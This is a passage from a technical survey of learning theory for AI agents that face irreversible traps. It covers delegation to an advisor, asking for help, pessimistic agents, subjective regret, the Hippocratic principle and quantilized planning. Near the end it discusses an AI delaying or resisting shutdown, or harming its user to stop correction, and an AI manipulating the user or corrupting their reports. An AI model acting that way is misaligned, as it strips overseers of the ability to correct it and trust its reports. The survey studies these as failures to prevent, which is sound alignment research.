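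For a more general solution, Kosoy suggests keeping the agent's policy close to the advisor's, as quantilization does. In practice, the agent has only a learned model of the advisor. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* argues that a common way of keeping an agent close to a trusted policy, limiting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, is unreliable for advanced agents when the trusted policy is a Bayesian prediction of what someone would do.

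A model of a person can differ greatly from that person in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance that an operator will open a certain valve, although the real operator never would. The KL divergence between the model and a policy that always opens the valve is only ln 100, or about 4.6, but the divergence between the real operator and that policy is infinite. An agent that delegates has some protection against this error, because when at least one of its remaining hypotheses assigns zero probability to the operator opening the valve, it asks the operator.

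### What else the theorem leaves out

The 2019 result covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the agent must know the discount factor in advance because η and m depend on it. For countably infinite lists of hypotheses, Kosoy had already proved that some algorithm's regret goes to zero, but gave no rate. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that a Bayes-optimal agent with a prior over such a list also learns. Plaut and colleagues prove guarantees for agents that ask for help in infinite state spaces.

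The result in the post about the sane advisor covers traps, although Michael Cohen commented that it seemed to apply only to ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can keep returning to every state. He was concerned that a step in the proof leaves out unreachable states, but it leaves out only those the agent cannot reach from its starting point. A running pump can crack, so the cracked state stays in the model even though there is no way back.

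The requirement that the true hypothesis be on the list is harder to meet. If the list omits it, the agent may press a deadly button without asking. The true hypothesis must correctly describe the advisor as well as the environment. Kosoy considers describing the advisor a modest addition for a very capable system, which needs detailed models of people anyway.

Kosoy also argues that delegation protects against hypotheses that behave like hostile agents. Such a hypothesis might predict correctly for years, so that the agent comes to trust it, and then make a false prediction at a critical moment that leads the agent into a trap. If the agent still has the true hypothesis on its list, it delegates, because under that hypothesis the advisor would never take the fatal action. The advisor's choice is then evidence against the hostile hypothesis. The agent loses this protection if it has already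 dropped the true hypothesis.

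## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's bounds for delegation assume a finite number of states. A working pump is hardly ever in exactly the same state twice, since its pressure, temperature and wear vary. An agent running one must apply advice from one situation to others, and notice when a situation is too unfamiliar for that. Some algorithms do this by measuring how similar two situations are, and others by reasoning about a very broad class of possible environments.

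### Getting through every step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. At each step the agent sees an input, such as a set of gauge readings. It either chooses an action itself or asks the advisor and takes the action the advisor names. Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the probability of getting through that step without a catastrophe if none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through all T steps:

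μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Most learning theory adds payoffs instead, which can hide a serious risk. Suppose an advisor never makes a fatal mistake, while an agent makes one with probability 0.001 at each step. The agent's average payoff is 0.999, almost the same as the advisor's, but its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is only about 1 in 22,000.

Regret here is the advisor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole task minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the task length T grows. Regret can shrink on longer tasks because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful throughout.

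The agent never observes the payoffs. An operator who uses a risky setting without cracking the pump still does not know how likely it was to crack. The agent therefore learns only from the advisor's answers.

### When advice carries over

Both this paper and its sequel rely on an assumption called local generalisation. Describe each situation s as a point in n-dimensional space, and let π(s) be the advisor's action there. The assumption is that some number L exists such that, for any two situations s and s′,

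|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖.

The left side compares two actions in situation s, the one the advisor would take there and the one the advisor would take in s′. If s and s′ are close, following the advice for s′ in s can add only a little risk.

Suppose the advisor opens a relief valve whenever the pressure is above 7 bar, and a closed valve adds a risk of 0.1 for each bar above that. An agent at 7.05 bar that copies the advice for 6.95 bar leaves the valve closed and adds a risk of 0.005. Local generalisation holds with L = 0.1. If a closed valve always cracked the casing above 7 bar, the same small error would be catastrophic, and no L would be large enough.

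Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They reply that spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm are then not really similar, and that a better encoding would place them far apart. This preserves the assumption, but the encoding must reflect where the danger begins, even if it does not specify what to do on either side.

Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without it, a single departure from the advisor's policy could be fatal, so the agent would have to predict the advisor perfectly. Plaut and colleagues prove that perfect prediction is impossible even for some simple classes of policies.

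### Why occasional questions are not enough

Even with local generalisation, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps cannot be safe in general. The negative theorem is that the worst-case regret of any such algorithm goes to 1 as T grows. This means that in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the advisor would certainly have avoided.

The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and two possible actions. It divides the interval into f equal sections. In each section one action is safe, and a separate coin toss determines which. The other action's risk rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, local generalisation holds whatever the outcomes of the coin tosses. The advisor's answer in one section gives no information about any other section.

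Suppose L = 1, the task has a million steps, and there are 10,000 sections. An agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it gets about half of them wrong. Wrong actions carry an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through the task is at most about 1 in 77,000.

The number of sections has to be much larger than the number of questions but much smaller than T. With a million sections, the wrong actions would be so mild that an agent choosing them on every step would still survive with probability above 60%. The theorem holds even if the algorithm is given L and all the inputs in advance, because it still lacks the right action for each section.

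### Advisors whose behaviour is learnable

The negative theorem allows the advisor's policy to follow any pattern, but real advisors may follow simpler rules. The positive theorem assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that contains the advisor's and is not too rich. Learning theory has two standard measures of richness for classes of policies that choose between two actions.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a policy class is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign actions in every possible combination. Rules of the form "open the valve above c bar" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule opens the valve at 5 bar and closes it at 6. In the negative theorem, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

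The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of errors that an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing the inputs one by one. For the valve rules it is infinite, because the opponent can always pick a pressure between the highest known to require a closed valve and the lowest known to require an open one.

The positive theorem applies if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that each one comes from a distribution that does not concentrate too heavily on any small set. Smoothness prevents the opponent from picking the pressure that the learner is least sure about. Under either condition, some algorithm makes both total regret and the rate of asking go to zero as the number of steps T grows. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).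 For n = 1 and a million steps, this gives a total added risk of 0.01 and 100,000 questions.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that an agent that can learn a class of policies in a world without catastrophes can also learn that class in a world with them, provided it can ask for help. They assume that local generalisation holds and that somebody competent is always available.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

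An agent that never switches on a pump will never crack it, but it will also deliver no water. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could learn to earn high reward in an MDP with traps and no resets while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* solves this problem for infinite state spaces.

In this sequel, regret is the advisor's expected total reward over T steps minus the agent's. Both start from the same state and then follow their own paths, so regret includes all the reward the agent loses over those steps by entering a trap. Local generalisation now concerns the transition probabilities. In any state s, replacing the action the advisor would take in s with the one it would take in s′ changes the probability of any set of next states by at most L · ‖s − s′‖.

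The proof uses three reductions, each turning an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem. One example has a million steps, n = 1, L = 1, and an advisor that follows one of two known policies.

In the easiest version of the problem, the agent predicts the advisor's action at every step and is then told the right answer. For a policy class with Littlestone dimension d, some learner makes at most d errors in this setting. When the agent cannot ask at every step, it asks at about k random steps out of T and updates the learner only on those. Because these steps are a random sample, at most d errors on them means at most about d · T/k errors overall. With two policies, d is 1, so if T is 1,000,000 and k = T^(3/4), or about 32,000, the learner makes at most about 32 errors.

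The next reduction limits the harm from each error. Before the agent acts on a prediction, it looks for an earlier state within ε of the current one where it asked for help and the advisor took the predicted action. It acts if it finds one and asks for help otherwise. By local generalisation, each remaining error adds at most L · ε to the risk of catastrophe. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, 32 errors add at most 0.032. Each answer also covers nearby states, so if the states span a range of length 1, the agent needs about 1,000 extra questions for each action.

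The last reduction, from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, needs no change to the algorithm. The agent's actions do not depend on the payoffs, so the limit on added risk holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues therefore count any harmful departure from the advisor's path as a catastrophe. In the example, such departures have a total probability of about 0.032. Even if each one leads into a trap and loses the reward of the whole task, regret is only about 32,000, or 0.032 per step.

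### The cost of many dimensions

In general, both regret and the number of questions grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. The exponent is below 1 for every n, so the agent eventually performs almost as well as the advisor and rarely asks. How long this takes depends heavily on n, the number of values that describe a state.

| Dimension n | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until average regret is 0.1 |
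|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.93 | 10²⁰² |

The same figures give the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. With ten gauges, it would still be asking on about half of its steps after a million steps, and would need about four million times as many steps to halve that share.

The agent needs many questions because it has to cover the space of states with familiar neighbourhoods. In ten dimensions, the theorem sets ε to 0.28 at a million steps. This is a very loose standard of similarity if each gauge has a range of 1, but covering the space still takes about 285,000 questions. Traps don't cause this, since Plaut and colleagues report that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state worlds in which every mistake is repairable. Recorded advice could reduce the need to cover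 the whole space with questions, but the theorem doesn't include any.

### How much the agent knows in advance

*Safe Learning* states that the agent starts with no prior knowledge of the environment. This is true in the sense that nobody gives the agent transition probabilities, rewards, a list of dangerous actions or even the value of L. The advisor supplies the missing knowledge, as in the two-button problem.

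The similarity measure also contains knowledge. Suppose two panels look almost identical but have opposite wiring, and the measure places them 0.001 apart. After the advisor has pressed A on the first panel, the agent may press A on the second without asking and lose everything. Local generalisation rules this case out by assumption, so someone has to know that the measure separates any two situations where an action is safe in one but deadly in the other. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they call a major open problem.

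The agent must also know a learnable class that contains the advisor's policy. If the class has only a finite VC dimension, as the valve rules do, the states must also be smooth. A deterministic machine with infinitely many reachable states does not meet this condition, so the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension.

Unlike Kosoy's delegating agent, this agent does not need a list of complete hypotheses about the environment, but it can only be as good as its advisor. It learns from the advisor's choices and does not use rewards. If a cautious advisor runs the pump at a tenth of its capacity, the agent will learn to do the same and have no regret by this measure. Kosoy's agent could learn to run the pump properly if the advisor sometimes did so.

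### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter drop the similarity measure and return to Bayesian reasoning. Their agent has a prior over a countable set of environments, which may include every computable one, and another prior over policies the advisor might have. At each step, it takes the environments in order of current probability, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these environments is highest. The closer β is to 1, the more pessimistic the agent is.

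In the earlier pump example, pumps earn 0.5 per step at the normal setting and 1 at the maximum setting, except for the one in 100 that cracks at maximum. With β = 0.95, the agent considers only the hypothesis that the pump is strong, because its 99% probability exceeds β, and chooses the maximum setting. With β = 0.995, it must also consider the weak pump. The maximum setting is then worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent chooses the normal one, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would still choose the maximum.

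Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent leaves exploration to the advisor. To decide whether to ask for help, it draws one environment and one advisor policy at random from its current beliefs and calculates the policy's value in that environment. It asks for help when this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or when the agent's worst-case value is zero.

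The agent with β = 0.995 has a worst-case value of 0.5. If it thinks the advisor may use the maximum setting, it will sometimes draw a strong pump, estimate that the advisor would earn 1, and ask for help. If the advisor chooses the maximum setting and the pump survives, the agent learns that the pump is strong and can use that setting itself.

If the true environment and the advisor's policy both have positive prior probability, the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the advisor's, and its probability of asking goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also show that the agent can do better than its advisor. In their example, the advisor tosses a coin to choose between actions that earn 1 and 1/2, and the agent learns to favour the better one. However, these results don't include convergence rates, and they compare the agent with an advisor who starts from the situation the agent has already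 reached. An agent already in a trap can meet this standard, so the safety guarantee depends on a separate theorem.

### Respecting precedent

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, such as a flood below a dam. It limits the probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause E without the advisor choosing the action:

P(agent causes E first) ≤ (1 − β) / (c · w)

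Here w is the prior probability of the true environment, and c is how probable a second environment is compared with the true one. This second environment is identical to the true one until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever.

The proof uses the same kind of imaginary hell as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, but here it protects against harm. Until E happens, both environments predict the same observations, so the ratio c stays the same. If the second environment is among those the agent considers, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses another action, or asks for help if every action has a worst-case value of 0. The protection fails only if the second environment's probability falls to 1 − β or below. Its prior probability is c · w, and a standard result about Bayesian beliefs limits the chance of this to (1 − β)/(c · w).

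Suppose the true environment has a prior probability of 0.1 and the version with hell is a thousand times less probable. With β = 0.999999, the agent's chance of being the first to cause E is at most 1%. With β = 0.999, the formula gives an upper bound of 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

The theorem's great attraction is that the designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. Cohen and Hutter require only that deciding whether E has happened takes no more computing power than the agent's class of environments allows. But to know that a particular β is high enough, the designers need lower bounds on both w and c, and for a simplicity prior over all computable environments, w may be extremely small.

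Cohen and Hutter reply that the advisor can control the system for a while first, which lets the agent learn about the environment and raises w. This helps, but it can't raise c, because the two environments make the same predictions until E happens. In the example, even if the agent became almost certain of the true environment, β would have to be about 0.99999 to keep the risk at 1%.

A higher β also makes the agent consider more far-fetched dangers. The theorem applies equally to every unprecedented event, including harmless ones such as "the clock reaches step 1,000", which no action can prevent. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing this event itself has to let the advisor choose the action at step 1,000. It would be equally reluctant to deliver more water than ever before. Once the advisor has caused an event, the theorem no longer limits the agent's chance of causing it again.

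### Mentee and its experiment

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed after showing the consequences of unlimited exploration, also has priors over environments and advisor policies. The more it expects the advisor's next few actions to change its beliefs about either, the more likely it is to ask for help. Its prior contains only finite uncertainty, so it has a finite amount to learn, and its probability of asking goes to zero. Like the pessimistic agent, it eventually does at least as well as the advisor would from the situation the agent has reached.

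When Mentee does not ask, it maximises expected reward. With 99-to-1 odds that the pump is strong, it would choose the maximum setting unless it happened to ask. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim only that its exploration is safe, and acknowledge that it may destroy itself while acting on mistaken beliefs.

Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, traps and reward dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 at each step, and a trap gave −30 at every step forever. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The advisor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its advisor and more than three agents that explore for themselves, including Inq and a Thompson sampling agent. Mentee asked for help on about 6.7% of steps.

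The three other agents fell into traps, which is not surprising because they had no advisor. The comparison with the advisor is more informative, because it shows that an agent can learn from someone who knows only what to avoid and still find the rewards by itself. The experiment used an approximate planner that looked six moves ahead. Mentee also knew that the advisor chose at random among some set of permitted directions in each cell, so the experiment provides little evidence about advisors whose behaviour is harder to model.

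Both Bayesian agents let the advisor act instead of asking the advisor to approve a plan. Cohen and colleagues would prefer a system in which a person blocks dangerous actions, if that person could recognise them in time. But an advisor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is too complicated to find by chance, and may fail to recognise it when an agent starts it.

### What each agent gives up

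| Agent | What it needs besides an advisor | Reward | Protection from harm | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues' agent for MDPs | A similarity measure and a learnable class of policies | Average regret against the advisor goes to zero, with traps counted | Total added risk goes to zero | Very slow in many dimensions; cannot surpass the advisor |
| Pessimistic agent | Priors that include the true environment and the advisor's policy | Eventually at least the advisor's, from wherever the agent is | Probably never the first to cause an event by itself | No practical algorithm for broad classes; asks about harmless novelties |
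| Mentee | The same kind of priors | The same | Only while exploring | No practical algorithm for broad classes; may gamble on its beliefs |

Only the agent for MDPs has a rate, and the rate is useful only if a few numbers describe everything relevant about a situation. Even then, the agent's algorithm is not ready for practical use, because it must construct a finite set of policies that approximates the whole class. The pessimistic agent covers far more kinds of environments and can protect against dangers nobody has listed, but nobody can run it in the general case or easily check whether its β is high enough.

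### When nobody is available to ask

An advisor for every deployed system may be too expensive, and some decisions cannot wait for an answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the advisor with the option of doing nothing. The agent already has a policy that works well in familiar conditions. At each step it either follows that policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, or abstains, which earns 0. The policy's reward is positive at the origin, which represents the most familiar input, and changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs.

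They prove that caution is necessary. If inputs can be so unfamiliar that their average distance from the origin is infinite, an algorithm that always follows the policy on the first step can have infinite expected regret. For example, with a reward of 1 − L · ‖x‖, the expected loss on that step alone is infinite.

Caution does not always give sublinear regret. Suppose every input lies at distance T from the origin, and the policy earns either 1 everywhere or 1 − L · T at that distance. An agent that tries the policy even once loses an amount proportional to T in the bad case, while an agent that never tries it loses T in the good case. As with the two buttons, no algorithm can have sublinear regret in both cases.

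Their algorithm never follows the policy when the input is more than about ln T from the origin, which is 13.8 for a million steps. It divides the region within that distance into small cubes. In each cube it follows the policy until the results show that the average reward there is negative, and then abstains in that cube for good. The mistakes it makes while learning can be costly, but their size is limited because no input in the region is very unfamiliar. Ignoring constants, regret is at most

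T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T).

The last term is the reward the agent may miss by abstaining on distant inputs. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the bound grows more slowly than T, but the logarithms make it weak at realistic horizons. With n = 1 and a million steps, the first term alone allows an average regret of 1.9 per step, while an agent that always abstains never loses more than 1 per step. The first term falls below 1 per step after about 25 million steps for n = 1, and after about 10²⁰ steps for n = 2.

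The agent now judges danger using different assumptions. It knows that doing nothing is harmless, that its policy works near the origin, how quickly rewards can change with distance, and how noisy they are. The first assumption fails for a robot that could cause harm by stopping halfway through an operation.

The model also has no traps in the strict sense. A loss of one million ruins a task of a million steps but hardly matters over a trillion steps, because the agent can keep earning reward afterwards. Liaw and Plaut suggest that MDPs with inescapable states would be a stricter model of catastrophe.

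## Judging safety by what the user already believes

Delegation protects an agent only from traps that its advisor can avoid, and sometimes nobody knows where a trap is. If one of two buttons is deadly but both look the same to the AI, its user and every expert, pressing the deadly one is bad luck that no design could be sure of avoiding. Kosoy therefore proposes a weaker requirement, that the AI act well in expectation over the user's beliefs, even if those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

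### Subjective regret

Kosoy distinguishes several reasons for wanting a regret bound in a world with traps. A theory of intelligence has to explain why agents succeed in this particular world, which was the subject of the exchange with Taylor. Someone who only wants a certificate of safety can accept a weaker guarantee, and for this Kosoy proposes a subjective regret bound.

Ordinary regret compares the AI with a policy that knows the true environment. Subjective regret compares it with the policy that is best according to the user:

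subjective regret = (max over policies π of E[U | π]) − E[U | the AI's policy]

Here U is the user's utility, and both expectations use the user's beliefs. Those beliefs include what the user would conclude from anything the AI observes, so an AI that notices a warning lamp should respond as the user would want.

Suppose the user is 90% sure which of the two buttons is good, but the AI doesn't know which one the user favours. The AI can ask the user, which takes one step and does no harm.

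| Strategy | Subjective regret if the user favours A | Subjective regret if the user favours B | Worst case as γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Toss a coin | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask, then press the user's choice | 0.9 · (1 − γ) | 0.9 · (1 − γ) | 0 |

The AI can now achieve low worst-case regret because it has to learn about the user instead of the buttons, and it can learn about the user safely. But the buttons are as dangerous as before. If the user's odds are right, one AI in ten still presses the bad button and loses everything, even though its subjective regret is close to zero.

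Real users change their beliefs for reasons that no rule of probability describes, and they may answer two questions differently depending on which comes first. Kosoy's fullest statement of subjective regret covers such users by treating each possible history as a separate player in a game. Each player is the user after that history, with the beliefs and goals they have then. An equilibrium is a policy that none of these players would want to change at their own step, given what the AI will do at the other steps. Regret is the sum of how far each of the AI's actions falls short of the equilibrium, as judged by the user at that moment.

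This gives the AI a reason to help the user learn, as long as the user expects their own beliefs to become more accurate. It also distinguishes a user discovering what they value from the AI changing what they value. A pump owner who reads a water test may discover that purity matters more to them than volume, and the equilibrium policy encourages this kind of discovery. If the AI instead talked the owner out of caring about water at all, that would be a loss by the owner's original goals. The user's present beliefs also determine whether the AI should wait for better beliefs before doing something irreversible. If the user suspects that a hostile AI may control their keyboard next month, the AI already discounts what might be typed then.

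### When the AI cannot model its user

A subjective regret bound assumes that the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the bound guarantees nothing. Kosoy worries that an AI could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but unable to recognize that it should avoid one.

She therefore adds a second requirement, a limit on what she calls dangerousness. Let S be an event that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better controller for the pump. She compares two policies that both switch, when S happens, to the policy that is best by the user's beliefs. Until then, one follows a safe baseline and the other follows the AI.

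S-dangerousness = E[U | baseline until S, then best] − E[U | AI until S, then best]

If this is zero or negative, running the AI until S is no worse than not running it. Without the switch at S, an AI could pass the test by running the pump slightly better than the operator while welding the control cabinet shut so nobody could ever install anything better.

It might be possible to limit dangerousness even if the AI has no good model of the user. Suppose the AI draws 1,000 questions at random from a fixed list and correctly predicts the user's answer to each. If it were wrong about more than 0.3% of the list, it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting all 1,000 right. The AI could take only actions that are safe according to what it has confirmed this way, and follow the baseline where it has confirmed nothing.

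Kosoy also argues against this. If the AI needs debate to find out what the user really thinks, it has to know whether any rebuttal would change the user's answer. It can confirm what the user answers, but no number of failed rebuttals proves that the next one will also fail.

### The Hippocratic principle

In 2021 Kosoy proposed a related requirement, the Hippocratic principle. An AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone, in expectation over the user's beliefs. The AI and the user share the same inputs and outputs, for example one keyboard, and the AI decides at each step which of them has control. The formal version requires that, for every T,

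E over υ ~ ζ of [ ( E[V(T) | πᵘ, μ] − E[V(T) | πᵃ, μ] )₊ ] ≤ ε.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| υ | A possible universe, including the user who lives in it |
| ζ | The AI's prior over universes |
| μ | The environment in universe υ |
| πᵘ | What the user would do in υ without the AI |
| πᵃ | The AI's policy, which may include handing control to the user |
| T | The event at which someone measures the outcome, which must happen sooner or later under any policy |
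| V(T) | How good the situation at T is from the point of view of the user in υ |
| (x)₊ | x if x is positive, and 0 otherwise |
| ε | The small shortfall that the principle tolerates |

The operation (x)₊ prevents the AI from making up for harm in one universe with benefits in another. Suppose the AI improves the outcome by 0.1 in 99 of 100 equally likely universes and worsens it by 0.5 in the last. Its average gain is 0.094, but its expected shortfall is 0.005, so it fails if ε is 0.001. It would pass only if the loss in the last universe were 0.1 or less. Chance events within a universe can still offset each other, because the inner expectations average over them.

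The condition covers every T because the user might need to take over at any time. An AI might deliver plenty of water for a year by wearing out the pump's bearings. This would lower V(T), which measures the user's prospects at T, because the user would inherit a worn-out pump.

Kosoy argues that, by the user's own beliefs, running a Hippocratic AI they already have is at least as good, within the tolerance ε, as continuing to think about other designs. Continuing to think is part of what the user would do without the AI, so the principle already includes it in the comparison. The argument works only if the user knows that the AI is Hippocratic. The formula averages over the AI's prior, so an AI with a bad prior could satisfy it and still do harm.

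An AI can satisfy the principle trivially by always leaving control to the user. Kosoy therefore wants the AI to maximise the user's expected utility, with the principle as a constraint.

### Quantilizing a day at a time

Kosoy outlined a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning to show that an AI could do better than the user within this constraint. The user works on a task that either succeeds or fails, such as building a defence against hostile AI systems. At each step they report a timeline, which gives their chances of succeeding or failing by any future date if they carry on alone. The AI learns to predict the user's actions and reports.

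The reports are true unless something has corrupted them, such as manipulation of the user or a hack of the input channel. Corruption counts as failing at the task. An AI that aimed only for the most optimistic reports would have an incentive to corrupt them, and the theorem on corrupted rewards shows that observed rewards alone cannot reveal the corruption. The protocol avoids corruption by limiting how far the AI departs from what the user would do.

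It does so by quantilization, which Taylor had proposed as a milder alternative to maximising. The baseline here is the user's likely behaviour, and the AI draws a plan at random from the best-rated fraction φ of it. No plan becomes more than 1/φ times as likely as before, so if the baseline leads to corruption with probability p, the AI does so with probability at most

p/φ.

For p = 1% and φ = 1/5, the bound is 5%. Drawing five plans from the user's likely behaviour and taking the best has almost the same effect, since the chance that any of the five leads to corruption is at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. When a reader asked whether φ should be more than twice the probability of corruption, Kosoy answered that it should be much more than twice. At exactly twice, the bound is still 50%.

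The AI does not know p, but corruption counts as failure, so p cannot be higher than the user's true chance of failing. If the user is well calibrated, the chance of failure they report is an upper limit on p. Over a whole task this limit is too high to be useful, because people mostly want help with tasks they would probably fail. But they rarely expect to fail soon, so the AI plans only a short stretch and assumes that the user carries on alone afterward. It rates each plan by the chance of eventual success that the user will report at the end of the stretch.

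Suppose an engineer trying to save an old dam gives herself a 30% chance of success. One day in five goes well and raises her estimate to 40%, while the other days lower it to 27.5%. With φ = 1/5, the AI reproduces only the good days. The table shows what this guarantees if her uncorrupted reports are accurate.

| Engineer's chance of failing within the stretch | Highest chance of corruption under the AI | Guaranteed chance of eventual success |
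|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 39.8% |
| 1% | 5% | 38% |
| 5% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% (the whole task) | No limit | None |

As long as her chance of failing that day is below 5%, the AI can be sure of improving on her unaided 30%. Otherwise it can choose a larger φ or let her act on her own that day. At the end of the day she reports a new timeline, and if she still doesn't expect to fail soon, the AI repeats the process. Kosoy describes this as gradually bending the user's path towards success.

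In an early summary, another researcher overlooked the difference between failing soon and failing eventually. The researcher gave an example in which the user was 99% sure of eventual success, and took the remaining 1% as the limit on corruption. Kosoy called the summary about right but explained that the protocol needs a timeline because the user's overall chance of success is usually low. The researcher later marked the summary as not entirely right and replaced it with one that uses the chance of failing within the next hour.

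The protocol requires less of the user than Kosoy's earlier theorems required of the advisor. An ε-sane advisor never enters a trap, while this user may occasionally enter one but must be well calibrated about the near-term risk.

Small daily risks can add up. At 0.5% a day, the chance of corruption over 100 days could reach 39%, compared with at most about 10% for the engineer working alone at 0.1% a day. The AI could still be Hippocratic, because each day's gain in expected success has to outweigh that day's added risk. But a model with only success and failure treats corruption as no worse than an ordinary failure, even if a manipulated engineer might open the floodgates on the town.

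### Mistakes the user shares

The AI's safety also depends on how well calibrated the user's beliefs are. Suppose the engineer thinks she has a 1% chance of disaster in the next day, but a habit she considers harmless makes it 10%. With φ = 1/5, the AI calculates a limit of 5%, but the actual chance could rise to 50%. If her habit also tends to come before optimistic reports, the AI will choose days that include the habit more often than she would.

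One participant in the discussion questioned whether an AI that is much more capable than its user should rely on the user's judgement at all. Kosoy replied that someone deciding whether to run an AI can only maximise expected utility according to their own beliefs, since that is what acting rationally means. The difficulty is explaining how that person can trust an agent that knows more than they do.

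A common explanation is that people are good at evaluating plans but bad at finding them. Kosoy thinks this is incomplete, because people also evaluate some plans badly. It also fits poorly with inferring what people want from their actions, which requires assuming that they are fairly good at finding ways to get it. Kosoy prefers to assume that the user is good at both evaluating and finding plans but lacks some of the AI's actions and observations. For example, the AI might have a computer whose results the user cannot predict. A chess player who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search of the game can be sure the move is good without seeing why.

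Formalizing this requires a theory of a user who is uncertain about the results of calculations. Kosoy hopes to develop that theory using hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified, like those Aryal and colleagues use. The participant agreed that this was a better model, but still would not want an AI to use it when inferring his values.

### Good moves that people misjudge

The same participant pointed out that the protocol seems to reach superhuman results only through situations that people recognise as good. Chess programs beat humans partly by making moves that many people think are bad. A program could perhaps play only moves that people approve of and still beat everyone, but people might approve of many of those moves for the wrong reasons.

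In her reply, Kosoy applies the protocol to chess. In each cycle, the AI looks for a short sequence of moves that the user would need luck to find and that leads to a position the user considers good. If it does this throughout the game, it plays substantially better than the user but worse than a program that only tries to win. Kosoy therefore concedes that such an AI might not be able to compete with an unaligned one without this constraint, though she thinks its performance might be good enough anyway. This claim seems more plausible for designing a defence in advance than for direct competition with a hostile system.

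Another limitation is that the AI can do only what the user might have done. Even if the user had some chance of taking each action, many *sequences* of actions would still be too unlikely for a quantilizer to follow. Kosoy calls this limitation "the price of safety", but adds that quantilization merely proves that a solution exists. The AI is defined as maximising the user's expected utility under the Hippocratic constraint, and there may be better ways to do so, perhaps by assuming that the user is nearly rational.

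The participant's strongest objection was about repetition. Suppose an AI would most like to turn off the stars, to save their energy until the universe is colder, and people find this frightening. Quantilizing once over complete plans makes this outcome very unlikely, because almost nobody would turn off the stars unaided. But an AI that quantilizes repeatedly could choose, at each step, a slightly unusual action that brings it closer to its goal. With φ = 1/5, ten rounds can multiply the probability of a sequence by 5¹⁰, or almost ten million. An outcome with a baseline probability of one in ten million could then become nearly certain.

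Kosoy answered that, under the protocol, the AI tries in each stretch only to improve the user's evaluation at the end of that stretch, and has no distant goal to steer towards in small steps. The participant accepted this, but noted that the protocol then relies heavily on the user's evaluations.

Kosoy's reply removes the hidden goal, but the factor of ten million still applies to any sequence in which the user considers each step an improvement. People sometimes approve changes one at a time that they would have rejected as a whole. The AI could then take them far from anything they would have done alone, even though every daily report was honest. The guarantee still holds if each report correctly estimates the chance of eventual success, because that estimate would already account for the danger of going too far.

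### What corrigibility takes for granted

Alignment researchers usually call an AI corrigible if it does not resist its designers' attempts to correct it, for example by shutting it down or changing its program. An AI with low dangerousness behaves similarly. Suppose the user wants to shut the AI down and the baseline policy is to comply. The AI could instead delay the shutdown without doing permanent damage, or irreversibly harm the user so that they stop trying. Irreversible harm would make it very dangerous by the definition above, and so would a long delay, because reward is lost in the meantime. An AI with low dangerousness would therefore delay briefly at most, provided that the user's beliefs really favour shutting it down.

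But Kosoy sees a paradox in the usual reason for wanting corrigibility, which is that designers may have made mistakes in building an AI and want to be able to correct it. If they could have made a mistake that ruins its alignment, they could also have made one that ruins its corrigibility, and any mechanism added to protect corrigibility could be flawed too. At some point the designers have to assume that certain parts of the AI are free of serious errors, and Kosoy argues that corrigibility is well defined only relative to such an assumption.

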